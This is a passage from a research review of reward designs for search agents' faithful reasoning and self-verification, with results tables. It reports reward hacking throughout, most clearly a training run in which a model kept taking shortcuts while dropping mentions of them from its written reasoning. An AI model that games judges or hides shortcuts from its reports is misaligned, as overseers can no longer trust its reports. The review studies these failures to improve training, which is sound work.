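To supply the second term, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge 27,000 examples, then trained a smaller model on most of them to imitate Claude's judgements. The smaller model's judgements matched one researcher's on 91 of 100 examples. It checks the agent's reasoning against the retrieved text but doesn't check whether that text is true, so an agent could earn the bonus by reasoning carefully from a false document.

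The researchers introduced the bonus gradually after the first pass through the training questions. The table compares this version with three others. "Faithful reasoning" is the share of reasoning that the small judge accepted. The averages cover the two sets of questions used in training and five new sets.

| Reward | Accuracy, training sets | Accuracy, new sets | Faithful reasoning, training sets | Faithful reasoning, new sets |
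|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 46.0% | 42.0% | 68.8% | 57.6% |
| Correct answers and format | 46.2% | 42.8% | 39.7% | 35.0% |
| VERITAS, introduced gradually | 46.6% | 44.0% | 82.6% | 64.6% |
| VERITAS from the start | 45.4% | 42.5% | 87.1% | 72.4% |

With the gradual version, faithful reasoning rose by about 14 percentage points on the training sets and 7 on the new ones, though it barely rose on one of the new sets, 2WikiMultihopQA. Accuracy on the new sets rose by 2 points. Three repeated runs gave similar overall accuracy, which makes a lucky run less likely.

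The improvement in faithfulness is less certain because the judge that measured it also supplied the bonus. An independent judge could show whether the agents had learned to reason from documents or just to write what this judge scores highly. In the last row of the table, where the bonus applied from the start, the judge's scores were highest, but accuracy ended up below that of the gradual version. Zhou and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Lower accuracy alone doesn't prove reward hacking, since an agent can reason faithfully from poor documents and get the answer wrong.

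The row for format shows that a seemingly harmless reward can damage reasoning. Search-R1 rewarded its agent for formatting its output correctly. Accuracy rose slightly, but the agent often went straight from one search to the next without discussing what it had found.

Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, went further and made the agent grade its own evidence. Their agent answers questions about pictures, such as how long a photographed bird's eggs take to hatch. It can search for similar images and then search the web for text, proposing five queries for each text search. After each search, it marks every result 1 for useful or 0 for noise.

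During training, GPT-5 saw the true answer and labelled which queries and results were useful. The agent's reward was

0.9 × correct answer × search factors × agreement on queries × agreement on results + 0.1 × correct format

The "search factors" reward the agent for proposing distinct queries and avoiding unnecessary searches. After training, the researchers removed GPT-5 and the agent marked the evidence by itself. Soboroff's objection to using one model as both ranker and judge is weaker here because GPT-5 had information that the agent lacked.

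Because the main terms are multiplied together, a wrong answer earns at most 0.1, however well the agent judged its evidence. The researchers had found that agents could exploit separate bonuses to collect partial credit for wrong answers. But the formula also gives an agent no credit for recognising that none of its results answer the question. Declining to answer earns no more than guessing wrongly, so training still rewards guessing. DeepSeek's generator, by contrast, could earn 0.24 for recognising a failed proof.

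The penalty for unnecessary searches saves time and money, but it discourages some useful checks by teaching the agent not to confirm what it remembers. If the original model could answer a question without searching, the search factors fall to a tenth of their value whenever the agent searches. An agent that remembers the right answer therefore earns up to 1.00 for giving it immediately, but at most 0.19 if it looks the answer up first.

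The researchers trained the agent on 5,000 questions. It answered 65.3% of the test questions from the same set correctly, compared with 56.4% for a similar agent trained without the new rewards. On three sets that differed more from the training questions, its accuracy was higher by between 0.9 points (on SimpleVQA) and 9.4 points. GPT-5 graded these answers. When the researchers instead required an exact match with the official answer, the gain on the original set shrank from 8.9 points to 2.4, but the gain on the related InfoSeek set grew from 9.6 points to 11.3.

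The agent's marks were much less selective than GPT-5's labels. The researchers compared the two on 5,490 search results:

| | Agent marked it useful | Agent marked it noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 labelled it useful | 2,851 | 82 | 2,933 |
| GPT-5 labelled it noise | 1,495 | 1,062 | 2,557 |

If we treat GPT-5's labels as correct, the agent accepted 97% of the useful results (β) and 58% of the noise (α). About 66% of the results it accepted were useful, compared with 53% of all the results, so it had learned to filter out some of the noise. The tests on new questions measured only the final answers, so they don't show how well the agent filtered results for those questions. The higher accuracy may also come from better queries or better decisions about when to search.

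### Changing the report without changing the conduct

Training can change a model's marks, confessions and written reasoning, just as it can change any other output. Every form of self-checking therefore carries the risk that the model learns to write better reports without changing its behavior.

Google observed a change of this kind in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

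The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. A verifier that accepted any solution whose reasoning didn't mention a shortcut would have wrongly accepted solutions with shortcuts at those same rates. A developer who counted only the mentions would have thought that the model was behaving better.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the explanation that the penalty caused the drop in the other one. But the run was small and wasn't part of training any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems.

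The incident also isn't direct evidence against confessions, because Google's penalty discouraged the model from mentioning a shortcut, while OpenAI's method rewards the model for admitting one. But if a developer used the confessions to decide which answers to penalise, admitting a fault would lead to a penalty, and training could teach the model to stop admitting faults.

DeepSeek's design partly protects against this problem because the verifier grades the proof itself. Leaving a fault out of the self-criticism doesn't improve the proof's grade, and it lowers the reward for self-grading if the verifier finds the fault. The protection fails for errors the verifier can't detect.

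Google's result is more relevant to VERITAS, which also attaches a reward directly to written reasoning. An agent could answer from memory and still earn that reward by writing a passage that agrees with the documents. The separate reward for correct answers wouldn't expose this, since the remembered answer might be right. Abbas and colleagues' number-swapping test could help detect it by showing whether the new number appears in the agent's answer or only in its reasoning.

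Sathish and colleagues' agent could have a similar problem if a result it marked as noise still influenced its answer. A developer could test this by deleting the results marked 0 and rerunning the last step. If the agent had ignored them, its answer should usually stay the same.
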